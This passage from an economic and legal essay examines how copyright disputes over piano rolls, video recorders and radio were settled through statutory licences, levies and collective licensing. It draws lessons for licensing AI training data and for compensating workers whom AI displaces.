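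Under the formula, with the stake still at 100 and costs at 5 each, the ruling had to bring the two sides' estimates closer together to make a deal possible. If the defeat cut the publishers' estimate of their chance of total victory from 0.6 to 0.25, and the manufacturers' estimate of that chance from 0.4 to 0.2, the publishers would now settle for 20 and the manufacturers would pay up to 25. The publishers would get a deal, but for less than half of the 55 they would have held out for earlier.

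A ruling doesn't help settle a dispute if it makes the winner too confident. If the manufacturers had decided that Congress would almost certainly do nothing, and put the publishers' chances at 0.05, they would have offered at most 10 and the dispute would have continued. The bill in Congress probably did as much to produce the settlement as the ruling did.

The cable dispute supports this reading. Broadcasters held out for three years after the 1968 ruling, while the FCC's freeze still protected them, whereas the publishers of 1908 had no such protection from a regulator.

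### How the licence works

The 1909 law gave composers a right over mechanical recordings for the first time and immediately limited it, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law* explains. The owner of a song could refuse to let anyone record it. But once the owner had agreed to one recording, or knowingly tolerated one, any other manufacturer could make its own version by paying two cents per copy. This was the first statutory licence in American copyright law.

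The arrangement addressed the fear that Aeolian would control new songs through exclusive contracts. A publisher could still sell Aeolian the right to make the first roll of a song, but once that roll existed every other company could record the song too, so an exclusive contract was worth very little. The arrangement also removed the need to negotiate over each song, because the fee was the same for a hit and a failure.

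The two cents went to whoever owned the copyright in the composition. Adam Geibel wrote the music that White-Smith sued over, but he had assigned his rights to the publisher, so his share of any royalty would have depended on his contract. The law gave performers nothing, so a pianist who recorded a piano roll or a singer who made a record got whatever the company had agreed to pay for the session. Recordings had no federal copyright until 1972.

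### Sixty-eight years at two cents

Congress wrote the two-cent fee into the statute and gave nobody the power to change it. The fee stayed the same until January 1978, when the Copyright Act of 1976 raised it to 2.75 cents and gave a tribunal the power to make later changes. Prices had risen about sixfold since 1913, when the official consumer price index begins, so in 1977 two cents bought what a third of a cent had bought in 1913.

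The fee also capped what an owner could charge, because a record company entitled to the song for two cents had no reason to pay three.

The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges appointed by the Librarian of Congress, now sets the rate. Its *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) sets the 2026 rate for discs and downloads at 13.1 cents a song or 2.52 cents a minute, whichever is more. The 2027 rate will be 13.6 cents or 2.62 cents a minute, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026).

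| Year | Fee per song, in cents | Two cents of 1913, at that year's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1977 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 2004 | 8.5 | 38 |
| 2022 | 9.1 | 59 |
| 2027 | 13.6 | 68 |

Songwriters lost less than the table suggests if royalties are counted per disc. The royalty on a ten-song album was twenty cents in 1977, compared with two cents on a one-song disc in 1909. No one knows whether two cents was a fair price to begin with, but no one planned its fall in value.

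The fee froze a second time even though a tribunal had the power to adjust it. It stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022 while prices rose by nearly half, according to Missing Link Music's industry blog post *Breaking the Ice*. Keeping pace would have taken about 13.5 cents. The judges raised the fee to 12 cents for the next period, after what Castle describes in *2025 Mechanical Rates announced by Copyright Royalty Board* as a backlash from songwriters. Annual adjustments for inflation, set by a formula, began only after that.

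### Does anyone want to repeal it?

Scholars have long criticised the licence as rigid price-fixing. They include Robert Merges, who disagrees with Wu about what owners can achieve by private contract. Wu replied in 2004 that neither side covered by the licence had seriously tried to get rid of it. When Congress rewrote the law in 1976, composers' representatives did not ask for repeal and wanted only a fee that could change.

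That reply was stronger in 2004 than it is now. Most of the money at issue today comes from streaming services, which pay songwriters and publishers mainly a percentage of revenue. A percentage keeps up with inflation, but the payment depends on how the rules define revenue. In 2024 Spotify began counting its ordinary paid subscriptions as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which entitled it to a lower rate. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Democrat and Republican lawmakers unite to question Spotify bundle move*, Sony's publishing arm said its American songwriters' mechanical royalties from Spotify fell by about 20 per cent. The body that collects the royalties sued Spotify over the change.

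The publishers' trade association then asked Congress to let owners who met certain conditions withdraw from the licence and negotiate freely, while others could keep using the statutory rate (NMPA, 2024). The proposal falls short of repeal, and a year later the association still supported the body that administers the licence (NMPA, 2025). But it would change the bargain of 1909 a great deal, because if owners could leave whenever the market offered more, the statutory rate would become a guaranteed minimum instead of a ceiling.

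The two sides are far apart in the current rate proceeding. Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) sets out their proposals for 2028 to 2032. The main rate, including performance royalties, is 15.3 per cent of a service's revenue in 2026 and 15.35 per cent in 2027. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rate, while Amazon wants 13.4 per cent. Publishers and songwriters want the greatest of 20 per cent and three other measures, one of which is 40 per cent of what the services pay record labels.

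Record labels negotiate with the services directly and can withhold their recordings. Even if songwriters won the 40 per cent, labels would receive two and a half times as much. Labels also pay for recording and promotion, so the licence can't explain the whole gap, but publishers blame it for much of it. In 1909 songwriters had a legal claim and record makers had no copyright in their recordings, but record makers now have the stronger right.

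All of these proposals assume that the licence will continue, and the previous round suggests why both sides can accept it. In 2021 Spotify and Pandora proposed 10.5 per cent and the publishers proposed 20. About ten months later they settled on a rate that rises from 15.1 to 15.35 per cent, almost exactly halfway between the two proposals. The manufacturers in 1908 stood to lose access to every song, whereas the two sides in 2022 were arguing over less than a tenth of revenue, in front of a board whose past decisions they had all read. Both *J* and the gap between *p* and *q* were smaller than in 1908, and the two sides settled quickly.

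### What this implies for AI

Owners and AI developers are roughly where publishers and roll makers were in 1906. Giella (2026) reported in November, in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, that federal courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent. Copyright bills are also pending in Congress. Both sides describe the stakes as enormous, so by the formula they can reach a deal only if they disagree very little about the odds.

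A clear court defeat for either side could lead to a deal. If the developers lose, owners gain a right to refuse, and the developers will have the same reason as the roll makers to want a statutory licence. If the owners lose, they can still expect a payment so long as developers think Congress might reverse the ruling. Owners who rely on the courts alone would take a larger risk than the publishers did, because losing without a bill in Congress would leave them very little to bargain with. Mixed rulings that let both sides keep hoping to win could prolong the fight.

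A licence fee modelled on the 1909 law would again go to the copyright holder. If a company trained an AI agent on recordings of its call-centre staff and then replaced them with it, any copyright in those recordings would normally belong to the company. Like the pianist who played for the roll, the staff would need a contract or a separate right of their own to receive any of the fee.

Any price Congress set would probably outlast the conditions it was based on. A fee of so many cents per book would need an inflation clause, and it would still rest on a guess about how much one book is worth to a developer. A share of revenue adjusts automatically, but a developer that sells its assistant inside a package of office software could argue, much as Spotify did, that only a small part of the price counts. American streaming rates expire every five years, so the parties have to bargain again before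 the terms get very old. An AI licence could work the same way, though five years may be too long given how fast the technology changes.

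## When the threatened side misjudges the harm: the video recorder

Two sides that agree about their chances in court can still fail to settle if they disagree about how much damage the new technology will do. From 1976 to 1984, American film studios tried to ban the home video recorder or collect a royalty on it. By 1990 they were earning more from video than from cinemas.

### How a bad forecast blocks a deal

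Suppose both sides give the incumbent an even chance of winning a ban. The challenger will earn 50 if its machine stays on sale, and a fight would cost each side 5. The incumbent expects the machine to cost it 80. An even chance of avoiding that loss is worth 40, or 35 after the cost of fighting, so the incumbent won't settle for less than 35. The challenger would lose 25 on average by fighting, plus 5 in costs, so it will pay at most 30 to settle. Since that is less than the incumbent will accept, the two sides fight.

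If the true harm is 20 and the incumbent knows it, the incumbent will settle for as little as 5, and any fee between 5 and 30 suits both sides. If the machine will raise the incumbent's income, the incumbent has no reason to fight. The only obstacle to a deal here is the incumbent's mistaken forecast of the harm, whereas in the cable example no acceptable fee existed because the firms' joint profit really did shrink.

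Each side gains by slanting its forecast, so neither can persuade the other just by stating one. A fee that depends on the harm measured later can get around this. If the challenger promises to pay half of the harm an independent body measures, the incumbent expects to receive 40, more than the 35 it expects from fighting. If the challenger expects harm of 20, it expects to pay 10, far less than a fight would cost it, so both can sign without changing their forecasts. The deal needs a measurement that both sides trust and a challenger that could still pay the 40 if the incumbent turned out to be right.

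### The lawsuit against Sony

Sony began selling the Betamax to consumers in November 1975. The first model cost $2,295 and combined a colour television with a recorder that held one hour of programmes. In its launch advertisement, Sony told viewers that they no longer had to miss *Kojak* because they were watching *Columbo*. Universal and Disney sued a year later, asking for damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against making or selling the machine. They sought nothing from the people who did the recording, and the one owner they named as a defendant was a client of their own law firm.

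Cable operators and makers of piano rolls had used other people's works themselves, whereas Sony only sold a machine that its customers used for copying. Wu points out that makers of such equipment have little interest in a statutory licence because they don't need access to the works. Sony could buy only an end to the lawsuit from the studios.

Much of the 1979 trial concerned harm. The studios predicted that recording would reduce audiences for live television, reruns and cinemas, and that viewers would skip the advertisements. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) sets out the evidence. Each side had surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978, and both surveys found that most owners mainly recorded programmes to watch once and then erase. In Sony's survey, 82 per cent watched at least as much television as before, and 83 per cent said they went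 to the cinema as often as ever. The studios admitted they had suffered no harm so far, and the judge ruled for Sony.

This evidence was a good account of how things stood at the time but a poor guide to the future. In 1980 only 2.4 per cent of American households with a television had a recorder, so a survey of owners in 1978 covered a small group of early buyers. The studios were worried about what would happen when most homes had a recorder.

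In October 1981 an appeals court reversed the decision but left those findings in place. It held that recording a programme just to watch it was not fair use, so the studios did not have to prove harm. It told the trial judge to reconsider whether to grant an injunction, and suggested that an acceptable alternative might be a continuing royalty, which would in effect be a statutory licence created by a court.

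### Exemption or royalty

Two days later, members of Congress introduced bills to exempt private home recording from copyright. In December Senator Mathias proposed the same exemption, but with manufacturers paying a royalty on every recorder and blank tape. A tribunal would set the rate and divide the money. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), hardly anyone by then wanted to stop people from taping, and the main question was whether copyright owners should receive anything for it. The studios later told the Supreme Court that they would accept a royalty.

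Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, argued for the royalty before a House subcommittee on 12 April 1982. He said recorders threatened film producers as the Boston strangler threatened "the woman home alone". Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) reprints long extracts from his testimony, including an estimate of the damage based on a survey in which 250 households recorded 93 films in three days. If those households kept 56 of the films, and the country's 2.4 million households with recorders did the same all year, they would collect films worth $3.2 billion at $50 a cassette.

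That comes to 27 films, or about $1,360, for each household each year. The extract puts the total at 6.5 million films, but the survey figures and the $3.2 billion both imply about 65 million. Few families would have spent close to that much on cassettes. The estimate also equaled four-fifths of the studios' total income in 1980.

Charles Ferris, speaking for a coalition that defended home recording, answered that the trial judge had found no harm and that Congress should therefore grant the exemption. Eugene Kummel, an advertising executive, told the subcommittee that most people would not cut out the commercials and that his industry would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped programs.

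In 1983 Mathias and Representative Don Edwards tried again, with a bill that required the two sides to negotiate a rate and to enter binding arbitration if they failed. Edwards said that copyright owners should not have to prove economic harm. The studios had already failed to prove it once, so this would have helped them, but the manufacturers would have had to pay for damage they did not believe in. The Supreme Court had also agreed to hear Sony's appeal, which gave the manufacturers a good reason to wait.

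### The ruling that ended the talks

The Court ruled for Sony in January 1984 by five votes to four. It borrowed from patent law the idea that a seller of ordinary goods is not responsible for every use buyers make of them. Under the resulting Sony rule, selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

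The Betamax passed the Court's test for two reasons. First, many owners of programmes did not mind home recording. Officials of the main sports leagues said so at the trial, as did Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's programme. Universal and Disney together supplied well under a tenth of what was on television. Second, the Court held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, even without the owner's consent. An owner who objects to private, non-commercial copying has to offer evidence of probable future harm, and the studios had not shown that the harm they forecast was likely.

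The publishers' defeat of 1908 and the broadcasters' defeat of 1974 both ended in a statutory licence, but the studios' defeat did not. The manufacturers needed no licence, and a tax on recorders was becoming harder to justify to voters, who bought 4.1 million in 1983 and 7.6 million in 1984. The studios also had less and less to complain about. Wu writes that the industry slowly concluded that suppressing the recorder might not be in its interest. It was still pressing for an anti-copying device in 1986, but an opponent told a Senate committee that recorders would bring the film industry $1.8 billion in cassette business that year, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

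### Where the video money came from

The film history *The Brave New Ancillary World* gives the studios' income by source.

| Source | 1980, $ million | 1990, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Cinemas, domestic and foreign | 2,094 | 3,300 |
| Home video | 280 | 5,100 |
| American television networks | 430 | 100 |
| Other television | 1,190 | 4,700 |
| Total | 3,994 | 13,200 |

Home video's share of total income rose from 7 per cent to nearly 39 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about 60 per cent over the decade, so cinema income roughly kept pace with inflation and total income about doubled in real terms. By 2000, according to PBS, cassettes and discs brought in 46 per cent of film revenue and cinemas 26 per cent. Valenti had quoted a forecast that 30 to 35 million American homes would have a recorder by 1990. The number passed 62 million in 1989, about twice the forecast, but the disaster he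 feared did not happen.

The studios earned this money by selling recorded cassettes, and they received nothing for home recording in America. They did not share directly in rentals either, because the first-sale doctrine in American law lets anyone who buys a copy of a film rent it out. A shop paid about $70 for a cassette with a list price of $99.95, and the studio received about $63 of the $70. If the shop rented the cassette out for 45 nights at $3 a night, it took in $135 and owed the studio nothing more. By 1988 rentals made up more than 80 per cent of the video shops' business.

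In 1981 and 1982 several studios tried to get a share of rental income through licence fees and surcharges, which the shops resented. The studios did much better by cutting prices and selling tapes to households. Paramount sold 2.5 million copies of *Top Gun* in a week in 1987, at $26.95 each. The following year MCA, whose subsidiary Universal had sued to ban the video recorder, sold more than 15 million copies of *E.T.* for over $175 million.

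The royalty that the studios failed to get from Congress would have been worth much less than their cassette revenue. At $25 on each of the 11.2 million recorders sold in 1989 and $1 on each of the 225 to 300 million blank tapes that Valenti expected owners to buy, it would have raised between $500 million and $600 million, about a tenth of what the studios earned from cassettes in 1990. It might also have slowed the spread of the recorders.

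A ban on video recorders could have cost the studios most of the cassette market. They preferred the videodisc, which could play films but not record them, and Americans bought only 1.5 million disc players in the 1980s, compared with 74 million recorders. The ability to record probably explains a good part of that gap, though disc players also cost more and the discs were bulky.

### Do incumbents always cry wolf?

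People usually conclude from the video recorder that threatened industries always predict ruin and are always wrong. *A Brief History of Disruptive Innovation, Part II*, written for the Disruptive Competition Project by an intern at a technology trade association, puts the Betamax in a long line of useful inventions that incumbents resisted.

Copyhype (2014), a blog that defends copyright, calls the popular version a fable. Only two studios sued. Twentieth Century-Fox signed deals to issue films on cassette within months of the Betamax's launch, and by the early 1980s every studio was selling cassettes, including the two plaintiffs. Several studios had licensed films for an earlier recorder, Cartrivision, which failed in the early 1970s. They had therefore foreseen the market for cassettes, but they feared free recording. This fear was reasonable, because someone who has taped a film from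 television has less reason to buy it.

The studios' prosperity doesn't show that home recording did no harm, because nobody knows what they would have earned if the machines had spread just as fast without a record button. Sidney Sheinberg, MCA's president, said afterwards that the damage had been worse than he expected, partly because home taping weakened people's respect for copyright. One part of the forecast came true, in that the networks paid far less for films once viewers had already seen them on cassette or pay cable. But the studios gained about fifteen times as much from video as they lost on sales to the networks.

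The Disruptive Competition Project's examples don't fit the moral very well. They include *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose printed edition ended as Wikipedia grew, so an encyclopaedia publisher who had predicted ruin would have been roughly right. They also include the makers of cable-operated excavators, who didn't pay enough attention to hydraulic machines until it was too late. Incumbents can overestimate or underestimate a threat, and a list of inventions that people now like is a poor sample for judging how often they do either.

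### Should the law let in a harmful machine?

Under the Sony rule, the test is whether a machine has substantial lawful uses, however much harm it does. Picker (2002), in *Copyright as Entry Policy*, objected that almost any product would pass. If a product did $100 of good and $1,000 of harm, nobody would produce it if its maker had to pay for the harm, but under the rule it goes on sale. Even if a $5 design change would remove the harm and keep the benefit, the rule gives the maker no reason to make it. The four dissenting justices also considered design. They noted that a recorder did not need a television tuner to play films from a shop, and considered whether broadcasters could send a signal that blocked recording.

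Picker tested his own objection by adding a 1 in 1,000 chance that the product would later be worth $1 million. That chance is worth $1,000, which brings the total benefit to $1,100 and makes the product worth having. He argued that a maker that had to pay for the harm would still build it, unless too much of the benefit went to other people.

Wu replied that wrongly banning a technology is harder to undo than wrongly allowing one. If a court lets in a harmful technology, the injured industry can go to Congress, and Wu was sure Congress would have acted if the film industry had nearly collapsed. If a court wrongly bans a technology, its backers have little chance of persuading Congress to bring it back. Wu also doubted that judges, or anyone else, can forecast the benefits of a new technology, and thought judges might give too much weight to harms they can already see.

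If Picker's product did $900 of net harm a year and Congress took five years to act, wrongly allowing it would cost $4,500. Wrongly banning a product worth a net $300 a year would cost the same after fifteen years, and the loss would continue.

Wu's argument depends on victims who can get Congress to act in time. The film industry could lobby as well as anyone, yet by the 1981 ruling about 3 million recorders were already in American homes, and recalling them was hardly practical. People with no trade association might wait much longer than five years. Wu's case against bans is more convincing than the case against payments, because a royalty would have kept the Betamax on sale, and legislators could have lowered it once the harm failed to appear.

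### The levy of 1992

Ten years after the video bills, Congress passed a similar bargain for digital audio recorders. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 protected manufacturers from copyright suits over these machines, and consumers from suits over private copying. In return, manufacturers had to build in a system that limited the making of copies from copies, and they paid a levy of 2 per cent of the wholesale price of each recorder and 3 per cent of the price of blank digital discs and tapes.

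Both sides probably found this easier to accept because few Americans owned such a machine yet. The Act divided the money between songwriters, music publishers, record companies and performers. It also set aside a small share for session musicians and singers, even though they usually owned no copyright in the recordings they performed on.

The levy probably never raised more than a few million dollars a year, a tiny sum for an industry with annual sales of more than $10 billion. Congress had defined it by the kind of machine. Digital tape and MiniDisc recorders, which it covered, never became common in American homes, and it did not cover ordinary computers, which soon became the main way to copy music. When the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, appeared in 1998, the record companies' trade association sued its maker under the Act and lost, because the Rio copied its files from a computer's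 hard disk.

### What this implies for AI

The 1982 forecast failed largely because people who bought video recorders needed something to play on them, which made them customers for the studios' own films. AI doesn't help every incumbent in this way. A news publisher may be in a similar position to the studios, because an AI assistant needs a steady supply of fresh reporting. But an illustrator whose clients now generate their own pictures has no equivalent of the cassette to sell them. Valenti's mistake is therefore very weak evidence that illustrators, translators or bookkeepers are wrong about the threat from AI.

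AI developers and the people they threaten could settle without agreeing on a forecast if payments followed measured harm, as in the example of the fee set at half the loss. A developer that believes AI will leave illustrators better off should expect to pay very little under such a deal, so refusing to sign would suggest that it was less confident than it claimed. Illustrators who expect the worst would be owed more if their losses grew.

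The 1979 trial shows the danger of measuring harm only once, and early. So few homes had recorders that the studios could not have shown much harm even if it was coming. Harm from AI would have to be measured every year or two, and developers would have to set money aside from the start, since the bill would be largest if the pessimists were right. Somebody would also have to separate AI's effects from those of a recession or a change in fashion, perhaps by comparing exposed trades with similar ones that AI has hardly touched.

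It also matters whose losses are measured. A fee based on the studios' lost network income would have paid them several hundred million dollars a year while their total income tripled. With AI, the opposite error of missing real losses seems more likely. Publishers' total income could rise while the freelance illustrators who used to work for them lose most of theirs, and an industry-wide measurement would show no harm. The measurement has to track the rates, hours and employment of the people who are supposed to receive the money.

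That method would work for displaced workers as well as owners, because a fall in bookkeepers' wages can be measured whether or not bookkeepers own anything. The money could come from a levy on AI services, but legislators would have to define the levy more carefully than they did in 1992. A levy on chatbots would not cover the same model built into an accounting program, where it may displace more people.

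## When a deal needs many signatures: radio

In the 1920s, a radio station that wanted to pay for its music needed the consent of hundreds of songwriters and publishers. Many of the most successful had joined a single licensing body, which could sell permission for all their songs at once. The stations still fought that body until 1941, although the songwriters wanted radio to succeed.

### Why each extra owner makes a deal less likely

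Suppose a new service needs every owner's consent to open, and each owner independently agrees with probability 0.95. The chance that five owners all agree is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. With twenty owners it is 36 per cent, and with a hundred it is 0.6 per cent. Each of the hundred owners would have to be 99.3 per cent likely to agree for the service to have an even chance of opening.

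The odds are this bad only because a single refusal stops the service. If any 90 of the 100 owners were enough for it to open, its chance of opening would be about 99 per cent.

Holdout makes things worse, because owners who are willing to agree have a reason to wait. Suppose a service will earn 100 once it has ten owners' consent, and it has promised nine of them 5 each, payable when it opens. The tenth can ask for up to 55, which is all that remains after the other nine are paid. If the service has already paid the nine and can't recover the money, the tenth can ask for almost 100, because the service earns nothing without the last signature. Every owner would like to sign last, and an operator who expects this may never start.

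The operator can remove some of the temptation to hold out by promising every owner, by contract, the highest price that any of them gets. If the tenth owner then asks for 55, meeting the demand would cost 550, and everyone knows the operator can't pay that.

Separate owners can also charge too much even when none of them holds out. Suppose radio stations need the songs of all four publishers, and the number of stations willing to buy is 100 minus the total price. If each publisher sets the price that earns it the most, each charges 20, so the total price is 80, only 20 stations buy, and each publisher earns 400. A publisher that cut its price to 19 would gain one customer but earn only 399, so none has a reason to cut. A single seller of all four catalogues would charge 50 instead of 80, sell to 50 stations and earn 2,500, compared with 1,600 for the four publishers together.

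The economist Cournot worked this out in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which brass makers need together. A seller that raises its price also reduces the other sellers' sales, but has no reason to take their loss into account.

### One licence, one seller

A *collective licence* deals with all of these problems. Owners let one body license their works, and that body sells permission to use the whole collection and shares out the money. With 192 owners and 500 stations, separate deals would take 96,000 contracts, but a collective licence takes 692. No owner can hold out to be the last to sign, and one seller sets one price for the whole collection.

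The same body can also raise prices. In the example, every station needed all four catalogues. If any one catalogue were enough to fill a station's schedule, competition between the publishers would push the price close to zero, but a body that sold all four would still charge 50, and half of the stations would go without. So a collective seller lowers the price of works that buyers need together and raises the price of works that can replace one another. Popular music is a bit of both, since a station can easily do without any one song but not without all of them.

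Noti-Victor sees the cost of dealing with many scattered owners, as well as market power, as a reason for the law to intervene in copyright markets, though he thinks scholars sometimes overemphasise this cost. A collective body reduces the cost by building a large collection, which also gives it power as a seller.

Wu calls the licensing body in the radio dispute a cartel of authors. He thinks such a cartel does less damage than a rival distributor that controls the works, because the cartel raises prices but doesn't necessarily keep a new technology off the market.

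### How songwriters came to act together

According to a story that Wu treats as legend, the composer Victor Herbert was dining at Shanley's Restaurant in New York in 1913 when the orchestra played one of his songs. When Herbert complained, the proprietor replied that the law covered only performances for profit, and that he didn't charge admission.

In 1914 Herbert and others founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), with 170 writers and composers and 22 publishers of sheet music. Its case against Shanley's reached the Supreme Court, which ruled for Herbert in 1917. Justice Holmes reasoned that restaurants are not charities, and that if music did not pay, "it would be given up". After that, ASCAP could sell licences to restaurants, dance halls and other places that played music.

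ASCAP sold *blanket licences*, which cover every song in the catalogue for one fee. A dance hall could play any of the songs without keeping count. But a buyer that played only a few ASCAP songs still paid for all of them, and could save money only by giving up ASCAP songs altogether.

### Eighteen years of bills and lawsuits

In the early 1920s, stations usually broadcast music by placing a microphone in front of live performers, in a studio or at a concert. Because the musicians were already playing, a station could easily forget about copyright. ASCAP offered stations blanket licences, at first for free or for very low fees, but many refused.

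In April 1923, 54 broadcasters met in Chicago and founded the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). Its first priority was to exempt radio from copyright, and within a year it had a bill in the Senate that would have ended copyright control over any performance by radio. As worded, the bill would also have exempted live performances played from printed music, so ASCAP would have lost its licence fees from restaurants too. Congress did not pass it, and Wu thinks radio probably never again came so close to a solution in Congress.

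At a radio conference the Commerce Department called in 1925, the two sides agreed on the principle that broadcasting could not continue unless stations could get music on a fair and permanent basis. But they reported that every attempt to negotiate terms had failed, and asked Congress to settle the matter, which it never did.

They agreed on the principle but still had a lot to argue about. Say a station earns 100 a year with popular music and 20 without it, and letting it play the songs costs the songwriters nothing. Any fee between 0 and 80 then leaves both sides better off. Wu thinks they failed to reach a deal because each side was still trying for a complete victory, the NAB in Congress and ASCAP in court.

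ASCAP was doing better. It had sued WLW, a Cincinnati station, for broadcasting a song called "Dreamy Melody" without a licence, and the case depended on whether a broadcast was a public performance for profit. A federal appeals court held in 1925 that it was, because the performer knowingly addresses a large audience, even if it is scattered and out of sight. The broadcasters had argued that judges should leave a new technology to Congress, as the Supreme Court had done with piano rolls. The court agreed that Congress should settle the question, but thought it had to apply existing law in the meantime. Other courts ruled the same way, and by 1931 most stations had begun to pay.

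The broadcasters then looked for other ways to weaken ASCAP. In the mid-1930s they backed a bill to repeal the fixed damages that copyright law set for each infringement. A songwriter can rarely prove much loss from one broadcast, so without fixed damages, stations could have ignored the law at little risk. Only the broadcasters supported the bill, and it failed.

Broadcasters had been asking the Justice Department to bring a competition case against ASCAP since 1926, when the department's lawyers found no grounds for one. The NAB's side filed a private suit in 1933. The department brought its own case in 1934 but asked for an adjournment after two weeks of trial, possibly in part because ASCAP and the broadcasters had agreed on a five-year compromise while it was under way.

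The broadcasters then got bills introduced in 35 state legislatures to ban copyright owners from combining to set fees, and ten states passed them. Wu counts this as another failure because federal courts soon blocked the laws, but in May 1941 the Supreme Court lifted the orders protecting ASCAP from Florida's and Nebraska's laws. By then the broadcasters had found a more effective approach.

### The boycott of 1941

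ASCAP admitted only composers with at least five hits. This shut out lesser-known writers and most of what the trade then called "hillbilly" and "race" music, now country and rhythm and blues. The broadcasters set up their own licensing body, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and signed up writers whom ASCAP had turned away. For about a year around 1941, stations stopped playing ASCAP songs and filled their schedules with BMI's and with music old enough to be out of copyright.

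Listeners' reactions are hard to judge. An ASCAP lawyer said in 1954 that the boycott had made radios much less valuable to people who enjoyed the best popular music, while some stations reported that the public liked the new songs. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Still, the stations kept up the boycott for a year, so the loss of listeners was presumably bearable.

The boycott worked by reducing what stations would lose without an ASCAP deal. In the earlier example, a station earned 100 with ASCAP's music and 20 with none, so it would pay up to 80. If BMI's songs let it earn 85 and cost it 5, it nets 80 without ASCAP and will pay ASCAP at most 20. A substitute can be worse than the original, as long as it is good enough for the buyer to manage without a deal.

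Stations had to act together to get this far. Each would have liked the others to pay for BMI, and any station that broke ranks could have attracted its rivals' listeners by playing the hits. The NAB clearly had its own problem getting stations to sign up, and it solved that problem, though Wu does not explain how it kept its members in line.

### The court that sets the price

During the boycott, the Justice Department brought another competition case, and this time ASCAP negotiated. In 1941 it agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Because the boycott and the lawsuit overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed to the settlement. BMI accepted a similar decree, so the stations could not use their new catalogue against a later rival.

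Cinema owners won their own competition case in 1948, and the parties renegotiated ASCAP's decree in 1950. The new version required ASCAP to license anyone who asked, at reasonable fees and on the same terms as similar users. If ASCAP and a user could not agree on a fee within sixty days, the user could ask a federal district court to set one.

The user can play the music before the court rules, because the licence runs from the day of the request. ASCAP therefore cannot threaten to withhold the music, and listeners can still hear it during the dispute. Cable subscribers have no such protection when a television station withdraws its signal.

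The court has had to set fees fairly rarely. In the early decades the parties settled every request before the judge ruled, and judges have decided only a modest number of cases since. In one of them, in 2014, the judge gave the online radio service Pandora a rate close to the one it had asked for. The possibility of a ruling is probably the main reason the parties settle, since each side can estimate what the judge would do and neither wants to pay for a trial.

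Wu points out that songwriters ended up with something very like a statutory licence. They had won a full right to refuse in 1925, but by 1950 they could no longer refuse anyone willing to pay a fee that a judge thought reasonable. Publishers had reached a similar result in 1909 after starting without that right, having lost in the Supreme Court.

### A long fight with nobody's survival at stake

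Wu stresses that no incumbent wanted to stop radio. The dispute over radio still lasted from about 1923 to 1941, roughly as long as the fight over cable. If a threat to the incumbent's existence were the main cause of long disputes, the one over radio should have been short.

Several other things can explain why the dispute lasted so long. The courts settled the songwriters' right early, but its value depended on competition law, the rules on damages and the state legislatures, and each of those gave broadcasters a new reason to hope. Coase was right that a market needs somebody to settle who holds the rights, but in radio that was not enough. Fighting also cost both sides little compared with the sums at stake, because stations stayed on the air and songwriters collected fees from most of them. Finally, the dispute was about a price, which has to be renegotiated every time a licence expires.

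The absence of a threat does seem to explain why the fight did so little harm to radio. The broadcasters of the 1960s kept cable out of large cities for years, whereas ASCAP never tried to keep radio off the air. This may be partly why judges gave songwriters full rights over radio, as Ginsburg suggests.

The tactics used against ASCAP later put its survival at stake. The 1924 bill and the state laws would have taken away most of its income or made it illegal, and no cut in its fees would have been a sensible trade for that. An industry that begins by haggling can end up fighting to survive if the other side attacks its right to bargain. The performers whom recorded and broadcast music could replace did have reason to fear the technology itself, and their union later refused for long periods to make records.

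### Are strong rights enough?

Robert Merges argues from ASCAP's history that if the law gives owners a firm right to refuse, those who deal repeatedly with the same buyers will find separate contracts too expensive and form a collective body to sell licences. He thinks such bodies handle large, mixed collections of works better than a statutory licence does, and has urged legislators to "stay away from compulsory licensing for new media".

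ASCAP's early years support this. Songwriters organised within a year of the quarrel at Shanley's, without any statute requiring it and long before any court supervised their prices. A fee that the parties renegotiate looks like a much better way to set a price than the two-cent royalty on recordings, which Congress left unchanged for 68 years.

Wu's main reply is that ASCAP's members did not compete with radio. Songwriters gain when more people hear their songs, whoever carries them. A distributor that owns works may gain more by refusing to license a new rival, and has no reason to form a body that would license it. On this view, the purpose of statutory licences is to stop incumbents from using copyright to shut out newcomers, rather than to reduce the cost of making many contracts. Wu also notes that a court supervised ASCAP's prices for most of its history, so ASCAP is poor evidence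 of what private bodies do when left alone.

Merges's own work on patents is also awkward for him. He and the economist Richard Nelson warned that a firm with control over a broad technology may rest on its laurels until an outsider threatens it, and Wu asks why the same should not apply to copyright.

Peter Huber, John Thorne and Michael Kellogg take the opposite view on cable in a 1995 treatise. They suggest that if the Supreme Court had made cable operators liable from the beginning, cable might have started more slowly but would probably then have grown faster. The failure of the FCC's consent rule after 1968 is some evidence against this, though not conclusive.

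Wu's argument is stronger where the owner competes with the user, but he separates authors from distributors too sharply. ASCAP's founders included 22 publishers, whose trade had fought piano rolls a few years earlier. They were willing to license radio because by then they could earn more from performances than by keeping music off the air. Wu accepts that writers rarely keep control of their copyrights, so a rule that depends on who wrote the work would seldom apply. It seems better to ask what the owner would lose if the new service succeeded.

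### The performers radio does not pay

When an American AM or FM station plays a record, it pays the songwriter and the music publisher but not the singer, the band or the record company. The Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* (2025) explains that the law treats a song and a recording of it as two separate works. Owners of recordings had no right over public performances until 1995, when Congress gave them one limited to digital transmissions, which is why internet and satellite radio do pay for recordings.

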